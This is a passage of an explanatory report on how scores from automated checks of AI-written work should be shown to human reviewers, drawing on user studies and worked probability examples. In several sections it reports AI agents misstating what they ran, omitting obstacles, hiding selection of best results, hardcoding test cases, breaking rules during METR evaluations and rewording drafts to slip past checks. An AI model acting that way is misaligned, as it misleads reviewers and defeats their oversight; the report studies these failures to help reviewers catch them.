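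The experiment provides only limited evidence about aggregate scores. The participants were crowd workers without specialist training, and the sentences were unusually hard for the AI. The AI's confidence came from repeated runs of one model, not from ten different checks. The confidence figures on these sentences were also low, at most about 62%. People might rely more heavily on a prominent "90%", but the experiment can't show whether they would.

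### Using confidence to assign work

Jain and colleagues also used the confidence figure to decide which sentences needed human judgment. Across all 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for a majority vote among them. But on the 280 low-confidence sentences, the human majority was right 71.3% of the time, almost 11 percentage points higher than the AI.

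The researchers accepted the AI's verdict whenever its confidence was above 62% and used the majority human verdict for the rest. Accuracy on the full set rose to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when the people also saw search results and quotations.

Some of that last improvement may come from practice, because people from earlier experiments could take part again. In the later wave, this division of work reached 90.3% with unaided people and 90.5% with quotations. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they measured the result on, so it might work less well on new ones.

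People did not decide the other 1,638 sentences, and the published averages imply that the AI was wrong on about 125 of them, or nearly 8%. Assigning work by the AI's confidence can't catch its confident mistakes, just as passing any number of checks can't reveal a fault that none of them can detect.

The confidence figure was thus useful for choosing what people should examine, although the most successful display left it off the screen.

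### Source passages and explanations

A separate experiment also supported showing people the source. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), 162 members of the public checked answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three science articles, such as a study's location or main finding. About 30% of the answers were wrong. Participants saw the whole article, the three passages most relevant to the answer, or an AI-written explanation.

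The researchers report how often each group accepted answers and how often its judgments were correct. Together, those averages imply the acceptance rates below:

| What participants saw | Average time per correct judgment | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 46 seconds | 91% | 26% |
| Three passages | 33 seconds | 84% | 19% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 98% | 60% |

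Overall accuracy did not differ significantly, ranging from 80.8% with explanations to 85.7% with the whole article. With explanations, people were quicker and almost never wrongly rejected correct work, but they missed most of the errors. A reviewer's acceptance had a likelihood ratio of about 4.4 with passages and only 1.6 with explanations.

The experiment probably exaggerates the danger of explanations from a well-designed checker. The prompt told the model to justify each answer, even the wrong ones, although it sometimes objected. But participants believed that a different AI was checking whether the answer was correct.

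Passages may also omit relevant information that is spread across a document. For answers that summarized or listed several points, people were most accurate with the whole article. The difference from passages was not statistically significant, but a link to the full source is easy to add.

Explanations can help people find errors in other kinds of task. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), Cohen, Feng and colleagues gave 80 people logic questions from the US law school admission test, along with answers from an AI that was right 60% of the time. People who also saw the AI's explanations got 72.5% right, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only its answer. Seeing the AI's probability for each option led to about the same score as seeing only its answer (47.0%). People who saw explanations also corrected 47.5% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with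 27.5% for those who saw only the answer.

On visual puzzles, however, none of the additions was significantly better than showing the AI's answer alone. In a smaller experiment with similar puzzles, explanations made people more confident but not more accurate.

The difference may arise because a logic question contains everything a reader needs to test an explanation. The reader can follow the argument and find the faulty step. To test an explanation of why a profit figure is correct, the reader also needs to see the filing.

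For the financial brief, the figures check could therefore show the passages from the brief and the filing side by side. A reviewer could then see that the figure given as net profit in the brief is operating profit in the filing, without relying on the tool's verdict.

### Colors and marks on the text

A display can also mark doubtful passages in the work itself. Reviewers' opinions of such marks are weak evidence of their value, as an early test at IBM shows. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions*, Do, Dugan and colleagues (2024) showed 104 employees an AI's answer about Beyoncé's films. About half of the answer was wrong. They tested three styles of displaying factuality scores, each by word and by phrase, for six displays in all. One style colored the whole answer from red to green, one colored only the doubtful parts, and one printed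 a number beside each part.

All six displays raised average trust in the AI that had written the answer, from 2.63 on a seven-point scale to between 3.21 and 3.62, with no significant differences among the displays. The answer was half wrong, but participants may have been giving the AI credit for identifying its own errors. Trust fell among the 17 people who had initially rated the answer as accurate, so the marks seem to have corrected some false impressions.

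Participants rated the answer's accuracy as significantly easier to judge with three of the four colored displays, but not with either numerical one. The study didn't measure whether people found more errors. The researchers also wrote the scores by hand and made them correct, and a real tool can't guarantee correct scores.

Translation offers better evidence, because researchers have measured how people respond when possible errors are marked. Translators often correct a machine's draft, and "quality estimation" software predicts where that draft is poor. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) had 24 professionals correct translations from English into Italian or Dutch. Some worked on plain text, and others saw possible errors highlighted. The researchers had planted 13 serious errors, such as a reversed number or a negated statement.

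Translators with highlights corrected 16% to 20% more of the planted errors than those without, but most said the highlights hadn't helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. Most translators who used highlights were slower with medical texts, but faster with social media posts, than when they later worked without them.

Italian translators edited more than twice as much when they had highlights, while Dutch translators edited about a third less. With only three translators per type of highlight in each language, individual habits could affect these results considerably. Translators did not clearly favor the highlights, even those based on other professionals' corrections.

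In the brief, the tool could highlight the wrong profit figure so that the reviewer doesn't have to search 40 figures for it. But the reviewer might then assume that unmarked text is correct. If the brief omits a lawsuit, there is no passage to highlight, and the reviewer could be even less likely to notice the omission.

### Names and number formats

These experiments did not test what to call a score, whether to show it as a percentage or a count, or how many decimal places to use. The argument about those choices is based on what the numbers mean.

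"Reliability 90%" sounds like a 90% probability that the draft is sound, but in the worked example, only about 73% of drafts that pass exactly nine of the ten checks are sound. "Confidence" and "quality" are misleading too, because they describe the AI or the work rather than the tests. "Checks passed: 90%" is accurate. A designer who wants to display a probability should first confirm that it is calibrated.

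Weighted scores need a different name. If the figures check has a weight of 5 and the other nine checks have a weight of 1 each, Draft B scores 64 because it failed the figures check. The label "Checks passed: 64%" would be false, since the draft passed nine of ten checks. "Weighted check score: 64" is accurate but not very informative unless the reviewer can see the weights.

A count is better than a percentage when there are only a few checks. "9 of 10" shows how little testing was done, while "90%" could mean 9 of 10 or 900 of 1,000. Counts can also show that some checks never ran. A reviewer who sees "7 passed, 1 failed, 2 not run" knows that the testing is incomplete, which a score of 88% would not show.

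Bands, such as letter grades, are quick to read. In *Introducing Quality Estimation to Machine Translation Post-editing Workflow* (Liu, Dai and Li, 2025), 31 translation students corrected machine translations with and without grades. An A meant that a sentence probably needed little editing, a B moderate editing, and a C extensive editing or a new translation. Students took an average of 0.95 seconds per word with grades and 1.27 without, a reduction of about 25%.

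All the students did the ungraded texts first and the graded ones a week later, so practice may account for some of the improvement. Liu and colleagues didn't measure the quality of the finished translations, so the students might have worked faster by skipping errors in sentences graded A. In interviews, some said they used the grades after editing to check whether they had missed anything, which would be a safer use. The study compared grades with no grades, so it doesn't show whether letters work better than percentages.

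The drawback of bands is that a tiny difference in score can move a draft across a boundary. Draft A scores 90 with equal weights and 89 if the figures check becomes a gate. If an A starts at 90, this change in the scoring rule would lower its grade to a B, though its text and check results haven't changed. Bands make most sense when each one corresponds to a different action, as in the translation study.

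People may also disagree about what words such as "high" mean, but words can describe situations a number can't. Renovate's "Neutral" label for updates with too little data is less misleading than a score of 50, which a reader could take as evidence of mediocre quality.

Decimal places are rarely useful. With ten equally weighted checks, every score is a multiple of 10, so the last digit of "90.0%" adds no information. When the figures check is weighted more heavily, Draft A gets 92.3% with a weight of 4, 92.9% with a weight of 5, and 93.3% with a weight of 6. The decimal depends on the designer's choice of weight, which nobody can justify that precisely.

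Measured probabilities are usually imprecise too. Suppose a team looks up 50 past drafts with the same check results and finds that 45 were sound. The estimate is 90%, but with so few drafts, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 96%. "About 90%" or "roughly 80% to 95%" would describe this estimate more fairly than "90.0%".

Color can mislead reviewers even when the wording is accurate. A green "9 of 10 checks passed" looks like approval, whichever check failed. Basing the color on the most serious failure would be safer, so that a draft with a serious failure appears in red and one with a minor failure in a milder color. The tool should also describe the failure in words, since some reviewers can't tell red from green. An IBM study tested colors on parts of an answer, so it offers little guidance on coloring an overall score.

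### Action words

Some tools also recommend a decision. Greptile, for example, pairs its top score with "Merge". In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond to such recommendations. Thirty-four people with programming experience reviewed nine proposed changes to Python code. They saw an AI's recommendation to accept or reject each change, sometimes with its reasons, and sometimes also with explanations attached to particular lines.

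| What participants saw | Agreement with the AI | Trust in the AI (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 67% | 3.41 |
| Recommendation and reasons | 89% | 3.77 |
| Recommendation, reasons and explanations in the code | 77% | 3.99 |

People often disagreed with a recommendation that came without reasons, so showing an action word does not guarantee that people will follow it. Adding reasons significantly increased agreement. Explanations in the code brought the highest trust but less agreement than reasons alone (77% versus 89%), perhaps because they gave people more details to dispute. This difference in agreement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

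In this experiment, every recommendation matched the project's actual decision, so more agreement with the recommendations meant more correct decisions by that standard. The experiment didn't test whether reasons would also persuade people to accept bad advice. Jain and colleagues found that reasoning and verdicts misled people when the AI was wrong. An error in assigning tasks also caused some code changes to appear more often with certain displays, which may have affected the comparison.

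"Merge" and "Approve" also pose a practical problem, because the right decision depends on how much harm a mistake would do, and the tool may not have that information. An instruction for dealing with a particular failure, such as "Compare the net profit with page 42 of the filing", would be more useful because the reviewer can follow it without accepting a verdict on the whole draft.

### Failures first or a row of results

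Showing all ten results lets reviewers see which check failed, but they may not use the information well. In the Greek marking experiment, teachers could count the correct answers, yet many still gave marks far from the fair one. A list with nine green ticks and one red cross could similarly give reviewers the impression that the work succeeded.

Reviewers may also overestimate how much evidence a row of ticks provides. *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues, 2026) observed 22 people checking claims in an article against its data, using two AI tools, a table and a chart builder. Participants trusted the AI more when several tools agreed. Agreement justifies that trust only if the tools make different mistakes, and correlated checks often make the same ones.

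Two changes should help, although these studies tested neither. The tool can list failures first, starting with the one that could do the most harm. If Draft B's failure on figures appears first, the reviewer can go straight to the figures instead of searching the whole brief. The tool can also group the passed checks by what they test, so that a reviewer sees "accuracy" separately from "presentation".

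Putting failures first also makes false alarms more prominent. About 21% of the brief's drafts that fail at least one strong check are sound, and reviewers who repeatedly find nothing wrong may start to ignore the top line. Showing the evidence beside each failure would let them dismiss false alarms quickly and correct wrong figures without reopening the filing.

### Two drafts in four displays

The two drafts from the worked example have the same plain score, but Draft A has only a wrong date format, while Draft B's figures don't match the filing. The table gives four ways to display their results:

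| Display | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|
| Named as reliability | Reliability 90% | Reliability 90% |
| Count | 9 of 10 checks passed | 9 of 10 checks passed |
| Grouped counts | Accuracy: 2 of 2 passed. Presentation: 7 of 8 passed | Accuracy: 1 of 2 passed. Presentation: 8 of 8 passed |
| Failure first | Dates are in the wrong format; 9 of 10 checks passed | Figures do not match the filing; 9 of 10 checks passed |

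A reviewer who sees "Reliability 90%" may conclude that there is a one-in-ten chance of a serious error. That happens to be nearly right for Draft A, but for Draft B the chance is about 58%, and nothing on the screen would show the reviewer the difference.

The display "9 of 10 checks passed" doesn't show the probability that the draft is sound, and it gives reviewers an obvious reason to ask about the tenth check. Hurried reviewers may not ask, though, and anyone who reads the count as "90% correct" will make the same mistake as with the reliability label.

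With grouped counts, a reviewer can see that Draft A has only a presentation problem and that Draft B has failed half its accuracy checks. The counts still don't show what is inaccurate. They also depend on sensible groups, since a designer who put the figures check under "formatting and data" would again hide the distinction between presentation and accuracy problems.

Reviewers draw the most useful conclusions when the display names the failure. Draft A's reviewer will probably fix the dates and then decide how closely to read the rest. Draft B's reviewer has a reason not to approve the draft until someone has compared the figures with the filing. Either reviewer may still treat the named failure as the only possible fault. Draft A still has about a 9% chance of being faulty, and none of the four displays would show a missing lawsuit. Reviewers therefore also need to know what the checks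 cover.

### The case for keeping one number

A single number is quick to read, and reviewers with hundreds of drafts can't open ten results for each one. It also lets them sort the drafts. Even a badly calibrated score can be useful for sorting, as long as faulty work tends to score lower than sound work.

The plain score from the worked example does this fairly well. Of 10,000 drafts, about 2,590 score 80 or less, and roughly 1,990 of those are faulty. Reviewers who read only these drafts, about 26% of the total, would see 66% of all the faulty ones. If they picked the same number at random, they would see about 26% of the faulty ones.

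Reviewers would see more of the faulty drafts if they chose drafts that fail at least one strong check, rather than those with the lowest plain scores. About 3,200 drafts fail a strong check, and these include 84% of the faulty drafts. The 3,200 drafts with the lowest plain scores, with ties at 90 broken at random, would include about 72%. The plain score puts Drafts A and B in the same place in the queue, although B is much more likely to be faulty.

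Numbers also make comparison easier. A developer can test whether a new prompt raises the average score across 200 briefs, which would be hard to judge from 200 lists of failures. But the checks and weights have to stay the same, or the average could rise because somebody added easy checks.

A tool can use the score without displaying it prominently when the reviewer makes a decision. For example, it can sort the queue by score, then open each draft with its failures and the relevant passages from the filing. The score can stay in a menu for people who want to compare drafts. Hiding the number reduces its influence but doesn't remove it, because reviewers may still guess that a draft near the end of the queue is safe.

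## What to disclose beside the score

A reviewer who knows that Draft A passed nine of ten checks still doesn't know how much of the draft those checks examined, whether the model that wrote it also judged it, or how often similar drafts have turned out faulty. A reviewer who has to guess these facts will often guess too favorably.

### What no check examined

A coverage statement states how much of the work each check examined and which kinds of fault no check covers. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) describes what can happen without one. An AI research assistant for a historical archive had a tool that returned at most 20 documents per search. For the year 1920, its output began "Found 20 document(s)", although the archive held 4,772. Another tool printed "Searched the FULL text" after reading only the first million characters of a document. Both tools had searched correctly within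 their limits, but an AI reading the output could not tell that the limits existed.

Jeffries tested whether AI verifiers would catch the resulting mistakes. The 30 test cases involved search limits, shortened lists or estimated page numbers. In each case, three models judged whether the tool's output supported a false answer, such as a claim that the archive contains exactly 20 documents from 1920. They accepted the false answer in all 90 judgments when the output omitted the limit, and rejected it in all 90 when the output stated the limit.

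The experiment tested only models. The fuller outputs also mixed facts with instructions, such as not to tell the user that a term is absent, so the effect of the facts alone is unknown. But a reviewer who sees only "figures match the filings: passed" has the same problem as those verifiers, because nothing on the screen shows that the check has limits.

Suppose the figures check on the financial brief reads only the first 20 of 40 figures. If a wrong figure is equally likely to be anywhere in the brief, the check catches 30% of faulty drafts instead of 60%. A pass then raises the probability that the draft is sound from 70% to about 76%, instead of 85%. Reporting the result as "20 of 40 figures compared, no mismatches" would stop the reviewer from assuming that the check covered all 40.

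AI judges can check less than their verdicts suggest. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani et al., 2026) studied 135 research papers that nine AI agents had written for a public benchmark. An AI judge had audited each paper for integrity, but only two or three of its criteria per paper checked whether numbers came from recorded results. The judge gave similarly high ratings to papers by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. When a separate program tried to trace every numerical claim, it could confirm only 14% of those in the Claude Opus 5.5 papers, which contained about 150 each, compared with 63% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

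The program misses many numbers that do have a source, so the 14% doesn't show that the other numbers were wrong. Alfaqeeh and colleagues hypothesize that the judge mostly saw headline numbers, which Opus 5.5 had reported correctly. A reader who knew how few numbers the judge had examined would at least not have assumed that its verdict covered all 150.

Coverage statements also need to include important blind spots. Nobody can list every fault the checks would miss, but the brief's designer knows that none of the ten checks tests for missing facts. Saying so would stop a reviewer from taking ten passes as evidence that the brief mentions every major lawsuit.

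### Checks that did not run

If a display of ten checks shows eight passes and one failure, a reviewer may assume that the tenth check did not apply when it actually crashed. *VeeReview* (Dautovi and Wu, 2026) keeps such cases apart in a tool that looks for evidence that code changes were tested. The tool has separate labels for a change with no corresponding test, a kind of test that is irrelevant to the change, and a claim of testing for which the AI judge cites no evidence that the tool can find.

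When a result is missing, "Not applicable: the brief has no charts" is safer than "not applicable" alone, because the reviewer can check whether the reason is true. During development, a smaller AI model returned invented categories instead of the ones it was supposed to assess. The tool then displayed "not applicable" throughout, so the malfunction looked like an ordinary result.

Dautovi and Wu also point out that a developer may have tested a change and recorded the result somewhere else. "No record of a legal review" is therefore more accurate than "no legal review" when the tool can see only part of a firm's records.

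An AI that reports on its own work may leave out the checks it couldn't run. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Instructions added to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

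Agents also misstate what they did. Among the papers Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied, the judge found one that reported ten repetitions of an experiment when the agent had run nine, and another that reported 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320. The papers failed 26% of the judge's criteria about what the agent had actually run.

When an AI scores its own work, the list of checks should come from execution logs that the AI cannot edit. Instructing the AI to report its checks fully makes omissions less common, but a log can record a crash even if the AI doesn't mention it.

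The log also has to record what each check did, rather than the message it printed. A log that copied "Searched the FULL text" would preserve the error that Jeffries found. For the figures check, the log should include the number of figures in the brief, the number compared, and the filing used.

Jeffries offers a short prompt that has an AI coding agent compare the text each tool prints with what the tool's code does, so that misleading output can be found before anyone relies on it. In the open-source agent system OpenClaw, this audit found a tool that reported messages as "not found" when they were just older than the history it had searched. A maintainer accepted the fix. A team could run the same audit on its checks.

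### Who or what wrote the checks

Suppose the drafting model confuses operating profit with net profit. If the same model writes the figures check, it may look up operating profit in the filing and pass the brief. A reviewer who doesn't know which model wrote the check could mistake that pass for independent confirmation.

Disclosing that the same model wrote the draft and the check would prevent this mistake. Reviewers learn less from being told that a different model wrote the check, because judges from different companies often make the same errors, as Kohli found.

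Readers also need to know which AI judge passed a piece of work, because the choice of judge can change the verdict. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second judge, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, grade 30 of the research papers using the same criteria as the official judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Claude passed 12 of them on integrity, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6. Compared with GPT-6 Astra, Claude was most lenient toward papers by Anthropic's models, but with so few papers this could be due to chance. The judges also ran in different software, so the model may not explain the whole gap.

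A disclosure should also distinguish fixed rules from AI judgments. Dautovi and Wu conclude that their AI judge responded to how developers presented a code change as well as to the testing behind it. This is weak evidence, because the judge agreed with human labels at most 60% of the time and the human raters often disagreed with each other. It is still a reason to tell reviewers, for example, that a rule checks the date format while a model decides whether the sources support the claims.

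### Past errors, attempts and weights

Reviewers mainly want to know the risk of error, and the past error rate is the most direct measure of it. Without that rate, they have to guess the risk from the score.

The rate has to come from past drafts with the same check results, because drafts with the same score can carry very different risks, as Drafts A and B do with scores of 90. If a team has too few past drafts to give a separate rate for every pattern of results, it could group them by whether they failed a strong check and disclose that it did so.

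The disclosure should include the counts behind a rate, because they show how much evidence supports it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues report that people could trace 78 of the 85 numbers their program had confirmed. That is 92%, with a 95% confidence interval of 84% to 97%. Without the counts, a reader couldn't tell whether 92% came from 12 cases or 12,000. The disclosure should also give the period covered, since a newer drafting model may make different mistakes. If the team has not audited enough past work to estimate a rate, writing "no error rate available" is better than leaving the line out.

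The number of attempts matters because a faulty draft has about a 7% chance of passing all ten checks. A model that keeps producing drafts until one passes gets another chance with each draft, and a reviewer who sees only the last one will overestimate how strong the evidence from its passes is.

AI agents don't reliably disclose this kind of selection. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe InnovationEval, a 2026 study by Owen in which agents ran many nearly identical experiments and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned the selection only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts showed they were aware of it. After Owen removed the selection that broke the rules, little of the claimed improvement remained. The count of attempts should therefore come from the logs too, and include discarded drafts.

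Reviewers also need to know the scoring rule before they compare two scores. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* gives an extreme example. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used more than 100 coding tasks to estimate how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% success rate. The model often broke the rules. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted those attempts as failures and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considered neither number a robust measurement.

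For a score based on checks, one line is usually enough, such as "All checks count equally" or "Wrong figures cap the score at 60". The date of the last change to the checks or weights would also help anyone comparing average scores over time.

### When a check cannot confirm something

Some checks can confirm that a claim is right but can't show that it is wrong. Alfaqeeh and colleagues argue that reviewers can rely on a confirmation from such a check, within its limits, but that a claim it can't confirm should go to a person and not count as a failure.

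The argument comes from the program that traced numbers in AI-written research papers. Checking only whether a number appears somewhere in the agent's files works badly, because the matching number may refer to something else. That test accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. One paper reported a result of 0.1000, which appeared 24 times in the files, but the best match was a configuration setting, not the result the paper described.

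The program therefore works in three steps:

1. It finds every recorded value that matches the number in the paper after rounding.
2. It scores how many words the sentence or table cell shares with the label on each recorded value.
3. It repeats the search with up to ten slightly altered numbers, and confirms the original only if its score is high enough and beats all of theirs.

To test the program, people traced a sample of numbers by hand without seeing its verdicts. In the papers set aside for the final test, about 69% of numbers had a proper source. The share was 95% among numbers the program confirmed and 57% among those it did not. A reviewer who treated the unconfirmed numbers as wrong would have been mistaken about more than half of them.

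The drawback is that people still have a lot to check. The program confirmed only about 23% of numbers. At the same rate, it would confirm about nine of the brief's 40 figures and send the other 31 to the reviewer, most of them correct.

An AI verifier could help decide which of those to check first. When Claude Opus 5.5 was given the program's best matches for each number, it accepted 95% of the properly sourced numbers but also 36% of the unsupported ones. The program accepted 13% of the unsupported ones. On numbers not used to tune either method, 51 of the 52 that both accepted had a proper source. When only the AI accepted a number, it was right 80% of the time. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend using the AI's verdicts to sort the remaining numbers for human review, not to make the final decision on them.

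This asymmetric approach doesn't suit every check. A failed figures check is strong evidence of a fault, and labeling it "not confirmed" would hide that. If the number in the filing differs from the one in the draft, the check should fail the draft. If the check can't find the relevant line, it should report "could not confirm". A tool that allows only pass or fail has to misreport one of these cases.

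The program confirms only that a number comes from the experiment the paper names, and the experiment may be flawed. In the brief, "matches the filing" is an accurate label for a confirmed figure, but "correct" would imply that the filing is also right.

### Whether reviewers will use disclosures

Busy reviewers may ignore these disclosures. General warnings have a poor record, as studies by Jain and colleagues and by Dong and colleagues showed. The archive assistant's standing instructions warned it about some of its tools' limits, but it still cited the wrong item to a user.

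Specific facts may work better. Jeffries had two models each judge 46 false answers written by AI agents. The models saw either the tool's output alone or the output plus the missing facts, and were asked either whether the answer was supported or whether it was correct. The table shows how often they accepted the false answers.

| Question | Tool output only | Tool output and missing facts |
|---|---|---|
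| Is the answer supported? | 96% | 61% |
| Is the answer correct? | 98% | 0% |

Asking the models to judge correctness didn't help when they lacked the facts, much as a general warning gives a reviewer nothing to act on. Giving them the facts alone helped somewhat, and doing both eliminated the errors. This suggests that the brief should ask reviewers "Is this draft correct?" rather than "Do the checks support approval?"

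But a model processes all the text it receives, while a person may skip it or, like many of the Greek teachers in the marking experiment, fail to use it. So although the evidence favors specific statements over general warnings, it doesn't show that reviewers will read them.

Very short labels can fail even with AI readers. The archive used separate numbering systems for documents and page scans, and agents confused them. Adding the tag "doc:" to document numbers only reduced the share of answers with this error from 100% to 94%. The tag was accurate, but it didn't indicate that a document number could not be used to find a scan. A label such as "LLM-judged" could fail in the same way with a reviewer who doesn't know why that matters.

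Readers may also fail to apply a caveat about one number to others that depend on it. One tool marked a page number as an estimate, then gave a second page number based on the same guess. Agents sometimes repeated the second number as fact. Similarly, a reviewer might read that the figures check covered only half the brief and still take the overall score at face value. If an important check did not run, withholding the score is safer than adding a note.

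Reviewers will probably also stop noticing text that is the same on every draft, so facts about the particular draft should come first. Details that rarely change, such as the full list of checks and their authors, can go behind a link.

### A disclosure for Draft A

Suppose that Draft A is the model's first attempt, and that the same model judged whether the sources support its claims. The tool could display this next to "9 of 10 checks passed":

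> The draft passed nine of ten checks, which all count equally, and failed the other because its dates are in the wrong format. About 1 in 11 past drafts with these results was faulty. No check looks for missing facts, so it's worth reading the filing's legal section. The figures check covered all 40 figures. The model that wrote this draft also judged whether the sources support it. This is the model's first attempt.

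The opening sentence identifies a fault that the reviewer can fix immediately. "The other nine checks passed" also shows that every check ran. If the chart check had crashed, the sentence would need to include that.

The sentence about missing facts identifies the blind spot most likely to cause serious harm and gives the reviewer a specific way to address it. A shorter warning such as "AI can make mistakes" would not help the reviewer find the lawsuit.

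The 1-in-11 error rate reflects Draft A's 9% chance of being faulty. On Draft B, the same line would read "more than half".

The count of figures shows that the figures check had no hidden limit. From the sentence about the model, a reviewer learns that the pass for source support is not an independent opinion. A reviewer with ten minutes should therefore compare a few claims with their sources before rechecking the figures.

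The number of attempts affects the error rate. If the work under review were the model's fifth attempt, an error rate based on first attempts would probably be too low.

The sentence about weights is the first to cut if space is short, since it matters mainly to someone comparing this score with another.

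## Thresholds, repeated attempts and audits

### When a score triggers an action

A reviewer who sees a misleading score may still read the draft and find the fault. But if a tool approves every draft that scores above a threshold, nobody reads those drafts, and any fault the checks missed is released with the draft.

Greptile limits this risk by requiring more than a clean 5/5 review for automatic approval, which is still in beta. The change must also have a separate risk rating at or below a maximum that the customer chooses. Low risk covers documentation, tests, styling and small code changes. Medium covers ordinary application logic, and high covers changes such as dependency updates and edits to core shared modules. The tool never approves critical changes, such as those to logins, billing, database migrations and public interfaces. Customers can also exclude specific files, branches,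 labels or authors. Greptile advises starting with low-risk changes only, and raising the maximum once a team has seen enough automatic approvals to trust the tool with that kind of change.

When a tool uses a threshold, a small difference in score can decide whether a draft is reviewed. Suppose the financial brief's tool approves every draft that scores 90 or more. Draft A goes out unread under equal weights, but if the figures check is a gate, it scores 89 and gets a full review. Draft B also goes out unread under equal weights, even though its figures don't match the filing.

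Thresholds inside a single check can cause similar trouble. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes grading criteria that gave full marks for passing at least 90% of cases. With 13 cases, 12 passes were enough, and a circuit design with a proven fault got full marks.

The right threshold depends on what a missed fault costs and what a review costs. A review is worthwhile if the chance of a fault is above this level:

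threshold = cost of a review ÷ (share of faults a review catches × (cost of a missed fault − cost of repairing it now))

Suppose a review takes 30 minutes and catches 80% of faults, and a repair takes 10 minutes. In the worked example, 4.7% of drafts that score 100 are faulty, compared with 27% of those that score 90 and 68% of those that score 80.

| Cost of a missed fault | Review if the chance of a fault is above | Scores to approve without review |
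|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 34% | 90 and 100 |
| 10 hours | 6.4% | 100 only |
| 100 hours | 0.6% | None |

If a wrong figure would reach investors, the last row is probably the most realistic, and even a perfect score doesn't justify skipping the review.

In the first row, approving drafts at 90 is right on average but wrong for Draft B, which has a 58% chance of being faulty. When the checks' error rates are known, a tool should therefore apply the threshold to the probability of a fault, given which checks failed. It would then approve Draft A and send Draft B to a reviewer.

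### Revising until the checks pass

Greptile's *Agent Skills* describes "greploop", a procedure in which the coding agent Claude Code revises a change to raise its review score. The agent requests a review, reads the score and comments, and makes fixes. It repeats this until the change scores 5/5 with no unresolved comments, or for at most five rounds. The agent also decides which comments are false alarms and marks them as resolved. If a team combined this procedure with automatic approval, a change could go from a low score to approval without a person reading it.

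A pass can be as reliable after several attempts as after one. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) shows that if every attempt starts fresh with the same chances, the probability that the accepted work is wrong equals the share of attempts that are both wrong and accepted, divided by the share that are accepted. For the brief, that probability is 4.7% whether the draft passes on the first attempt or the fifth.

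In practice, some briefs are harder to write than others, and needing several attempts to pass suggests that a brief is hard. Suppose 90% of drafts are sound for half of the briefs and only 50% for the other half, which keeps the average at 70%. Then 4.7% of drafts that get a perfect score on the first attempt are still faulty, compared with about 8% of those that get the first perfect score on the fifth attempt.

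Rerunning a check on an unchanged draft gives a faulty draft more chances to pass. If an AI judge passes a faulty draft 40% of the time and its verdicts are independent between runs, three tries give the draft a 78% chance of passing at least once. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calls one form of this "score-shopping". It accepts reruns after a technical failure, as long as the log records every attempt and shows that the work and the check stayed the same.

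An AI that can see which checks failed may also learn to satisfy them without fixing the fault. Instead of correcting a wrong profit figure, it might reword the sentence so that the tool no longer finds a figure to compare. Suppose such revisions raise each strong check's false-accept rate from 40% to 80%. About 826 of the 3,000 faulty drafts would then pass all ten checks (3,000 × 0.80² × 0.90⁸), up from 207. If the same 4,191 sound drafts pass, a draft that scores 100 would be about 84% likely to be sound, down from 95%, but the reviewer would see the same score.

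Formatting is easy to fix, so revision might get every draft through the eight weak checks. The probability would then fall further, to about 77%.

Revision can also repair real faults, which raises the base rate of sound drafts. If it repairs half of the faulty drafts, 85% of all drafts are sound, and about 92% of those with a perfect score are sound. The drafts are much better overall, but one with a perfect score is slightly less likely to be sound than it was without revision. Revision would have to repair about two-thirds of the faulty drafts to bring the figure for perfect scores back to 95%.

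### How often revision repairs faults

*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) compared first attempts with revised ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote fixes for 449 real software issues, along with tests for those fixes. Of the 229 fixes that passed the AI-written tests immediately, 50 (22%) failed the benchmark's own tests. The model then had up to 15 rounds to revise the other 220 fixes or their tests. Only 22 of these went on to pass the AI-written tests, and 14 of those (64%) failed the benchmark's tests.

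The eight remaining successes overstate the benefit. One of those fixes had been correct from the start, and revision broke two other fixes, so the net gain was five. Some of the difference between 22% and 64% is probably because the revised fixes were for harder issues. The model is also from early 2025.

Tests of newer models also show large gaps between scores on sample cases and scores on unseen ones. In *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), AI coding agents built other agents from written requirements, with two sample cases to practice on. Eleven runs finished with at least 90 points out of 100 on the sample cases, but their average on unseen cases was 9.9. In one of these runs, the coding agent had written the two sample cases directly into the code.

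The unseen cases also covered requirements that the samples left out, so overfitting to the samples does not explain the whole gap. The comparison is fairer on tasks where both sets of cases came from the same pool. On those tasks, the agents' revisions raised scores by an average of 13.1 points on the visible cases and 1.8 on the unseen ones.

Feedback can still help. When Wang and colleagues varied the number of sample cases on two tasks, going from none to two raised scores on unseen cases by about 29 and 34 points. *TDD-Agent* (2026) reports that three models' pass rates rose as the models revised code against tests they had written, though gains leveled off after six or seven rounds.

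Revision can also introduce errors into correct work. In *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026), a model retried 540 answers that a checker had flagged. It corrected 58 of the 473 wrong answers but got 50 of the 67 right ones wrong on the retry, for a net gain of eight correct answers. The model had initially answered only about 28% of all questions correctly, so a stronger model might introduce fewer errors.

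### Cheating that spreads between agents

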